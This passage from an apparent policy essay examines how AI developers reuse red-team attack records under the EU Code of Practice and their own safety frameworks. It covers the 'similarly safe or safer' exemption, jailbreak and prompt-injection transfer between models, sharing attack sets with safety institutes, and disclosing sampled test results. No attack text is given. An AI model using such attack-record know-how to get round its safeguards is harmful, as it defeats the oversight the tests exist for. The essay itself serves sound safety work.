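In a full assessment, the company doesn't have to repeat parts of "the model's previous systemic risk assessments that are still appropriate". This covers only earlier assessments of the same model, not those of its predecessor. The chapter's glossary counts fine-tuned versions, and versions with different tools or safeguards, as versions of one model, but it doesn't define how much additional training makes a new model. Even within one model, old attack results may no longer be appropriate, because changing the system prompt alone can sharply change an attack's success rate.

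How much a company needs to test its safeguards depends on how much the release decision relies on them. If a model knows enough to help build a weapon and only refusals and filters stop it, the company has to test those safeguards thoroughly. It also has to consider how people have already got around them, for which an attack record is good evidence, and how likely they are to become less effective, which a prediction can help estimate.

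The chapter also requires a safety margin that accounts for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A team that found only half of the working attacks on its last release should therefore leave a wider margin this time. The chapter doesn't mention choosing attacks by prediction, so a company that chooses them this way would have to justify it under these general requirements.

### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

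The Code relaxes some duties when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment that the company reported to the Commission's AI Office. The company must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The chapter assumes that a company knows enough about its own models, and about another developer's model only if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.

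The new model then has to meet these conditions:

- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company can disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other good reason to think the risk is higher.

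Most flagship releases won't qualify because they are more capable than anything the company has released before. The rule suits smaller, cheaper models and minor updates better. The table shows what the rule changes.

| Subject | Usual duty | For a "similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Independent outsiders evaluate the model as well as the company | Only the company has to evaluate it |
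| Access after release | Free access for outside evaluators, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
| Report on one of the company's most capable models | Update at least every six months | No routine update if the model qualifies for every risk |
| Public summary of that report | Publish if needed to assess or reduce the risk | Not required |

A company that uses the rule still has to run its own tests of its safeguards against jailbreaks and justify using the rule in a Model Report to the AI Office. But the rule removes the outside testers who might notice that the company's idea of similarity was wrong.

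That idea differs from the internal similarity that Angell and colleagues used to predict transfer. High similarity is a warning to a red team that old weaknesses probably remain, but under the Code it is reassuring because the company has already judged the old model's risks acceptable. Both readings can be right, since the company accepted the old model with its weaknesses.

The two ideas conflict when models have the same benchmark scores but different defenses. General capability only weakly predicts how well a model resists attack, so equal scores don't show that the defenses are equally strong. A company that knows of no difference in safeguards can rely on that only if it has looked for one.

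How much this matters depends on why the old model was acceptable. If it wasn't capable enough to help an attacker, equal or lower capability scores are good evidence that the new model is safe too, even if it is easier to jailbreak. If the old model was capable enough but its safeguards blocked attacks, the company needs to compare the safeguards directly by running the strongest attacks in its record on both models, with the same judge and number of tries.

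That comparison takes more tests than a company might expect. If 2 of 200 independent tests succeed on each model, both have a measured success rate of 1%, but the new model's true rate could still be about 3%. The chapter requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors like this.

An exemption can also end if the reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone finds a serious weakness in it. The company then has six months to find another reference or do all the work it had skipped. If the two models are closely related, the new one may well have inherited the weakness, so the team should try the attack on the new model immediately rather than leave it untested for months.

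### What developers' own policies allow

AI companies also publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly use them to hold companies accountable, so the exact wording matters. The frameworks' rules about repeating evaluations mostly concern what a model can do, not how easily someone can break its safeguards.

Early frameworks used numerical triggers for new evaluations. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Until a trigger was reached, developers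 could rely on older results for a new version.

Triggers like these would be a poor guide to when old attack results no longer hold, because even light safety training can block most PAIR attacks, as it did in Liu and colleagues' Qwen2 experiment. A team should retest attacks after any change to safety training, even if the change took little computing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, sets rules for the timing and external review of Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that under version 3.0 these reports give the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. The reports would be a natural place to explain any reliance on an earlier model's attack results. But a report requires independent review only if the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and Anthropic also considers the report significantly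 redacted.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses quick evaluations to keep up with frequent releases and occasional deeper studies to check whether the quick ones are accurate. A red team could do the same by testing a ranked selection of attacks, plus a random sample, at each minor update and rerunning all the recorded attacks from time to time. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer suited the company's newest systems.

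OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the EU's similarity rule for the six-monthly updates of Model Reports. OpenAI also considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code's exception is narrower because it also requires the model's tendencies and affordances to be unchanged. Affordances include the tools a model can use, and the Code lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails under the same heading. If a change made a model easier to jailbreak but no more capable, the Code would probably require an update, but OpenAI's wording might not. The difference may not matter in a serious case, since OpenAI separately promises an update if its basis for accepting the risks no longer holds.

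OpenAI's newest rules allow less reliance on results from earlier models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, distinguishes between research, use by staff and public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. Before releasing its most advanced models, OpenAI also retests their robustness with an internal system that attacks them automatically. Results from earlier models could help decide where that system starts, but they don't replace the new test.

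OpenAI also wants safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but described full safety cases as a goal the company was still working toward. A prediction could support one step of a safety case, such as the claim that few untested attacks in the record would work. The prediction would need support from a backtest and a random sample, and it couldn't justify any claim about attacks that nobody has recorded.

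### Who could build the full attack record

The best predictor of whether an attack will succeed on a well-defended model is often whether it succeeded on another company's well-defended model, but developers rarely have that data. After the 2026 prompt injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. OpenAI could study attacks that broke GPT-5 or Qwen, but it didn't receive the best-transferring attacks, which were the ones that broke Claude Opus 4.5. Only the UK's AISI and the US government's CAISI received all the attacks.

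Dziemian and colleagues published the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Publishing only these attacks gives attackers less help, but it also makes the public set a poor basis for predicting which attacks will succeed on a robust new model. The researchers offer to run the full benchmark on request, so a developer can learn how its model does without seeing every attack.

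The two institutes are in the best position to combine results across companies, but they don't automatically have the private records that developers build up between competitions. To make the record complete, developers would have to contribute those too, along with their failed attempts and test conditions. An institute could then rank the attacks for a new model, run the most promising ones, and tell the developer which groups of attacks worked.

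Withholding some attacks from developers also keeps those attacks out of training, although a developer could still collect them while an outsider tests the model. Under the Code, companies must not train without permission on prompts or responses from tests by outside evaluators who get free access after a release.

### What to disclose when a prediction chose the tests

Suppose a team has 2,000 known attacks. It tests the 300 with the highest scores and 100 drawn at random from the other 1,700. It finds that 42 of the top 300 work and none of the 100 random ones do.

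The report should give separate results for the two groups of attacks tested. Of the top 300 attacks, 42 worked, and none of the 100 chosen at random from the 1,700 ranked lower did. Combining these as 42 of 400, or 10.5%, would greatly overstate the success rate for the whole record. Saying that nothing outside the top 300 works would be just as misleading, because no successes in 100 random tests puts the upper limit at about 3%, so as many as 50 of the 1,700 could still work. The report should include that limit.

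Readers also need to know how the team chose its tests and what it left out. The entries in the last column are invented.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Attack record | 2,000 attacks, last updated on November 1, 2026 |
| Method of choice | Top 300 by predicted success and severity, plus 100 at random, with the plan fixed before testing |
| Attacks skipped | 1,600, none in the highest severity class |
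| Results | 42 of the top 300 and 0 of the 100 random attacks |
| Test conditions | Public system prompt, filters on, ten tries per attack, judge J |
| Accuracy on the last release | 60 successes predicted, 48 observed |
| Attacks used in safety training | 900 of the 2,000 |
| Reasons to test again | A new tool, system prompt or filter, or a report that a skipped attack works |

The Code already requires some of this. A Model Report must describe how the company ran its evaluations, give all the relevant results, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold. But the Code doesn't specifically require a count of the tests the company decided not to run. It does require at least five random examples from each relevant evaluation, although five examples from these 400 tests would include no successful attack 57% of the time.

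A company can publish these numbers without publishing the attacks. The Code allows the company to remove sensitive information from the public summary, so it can give the AI Office more detail. Outsiders working inside the company could check the rest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors with this access could confirm that the team fixed its plan in advance and drew its random sample of attacks at random.

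The company should keep a list of the attacks it skipped and the probability it gave each one. When someone reports a jailbreak after the release, the company can check whether the attack is on that list. If it is, the company should test the rest of that attack's group immediately and correct the published estimate.
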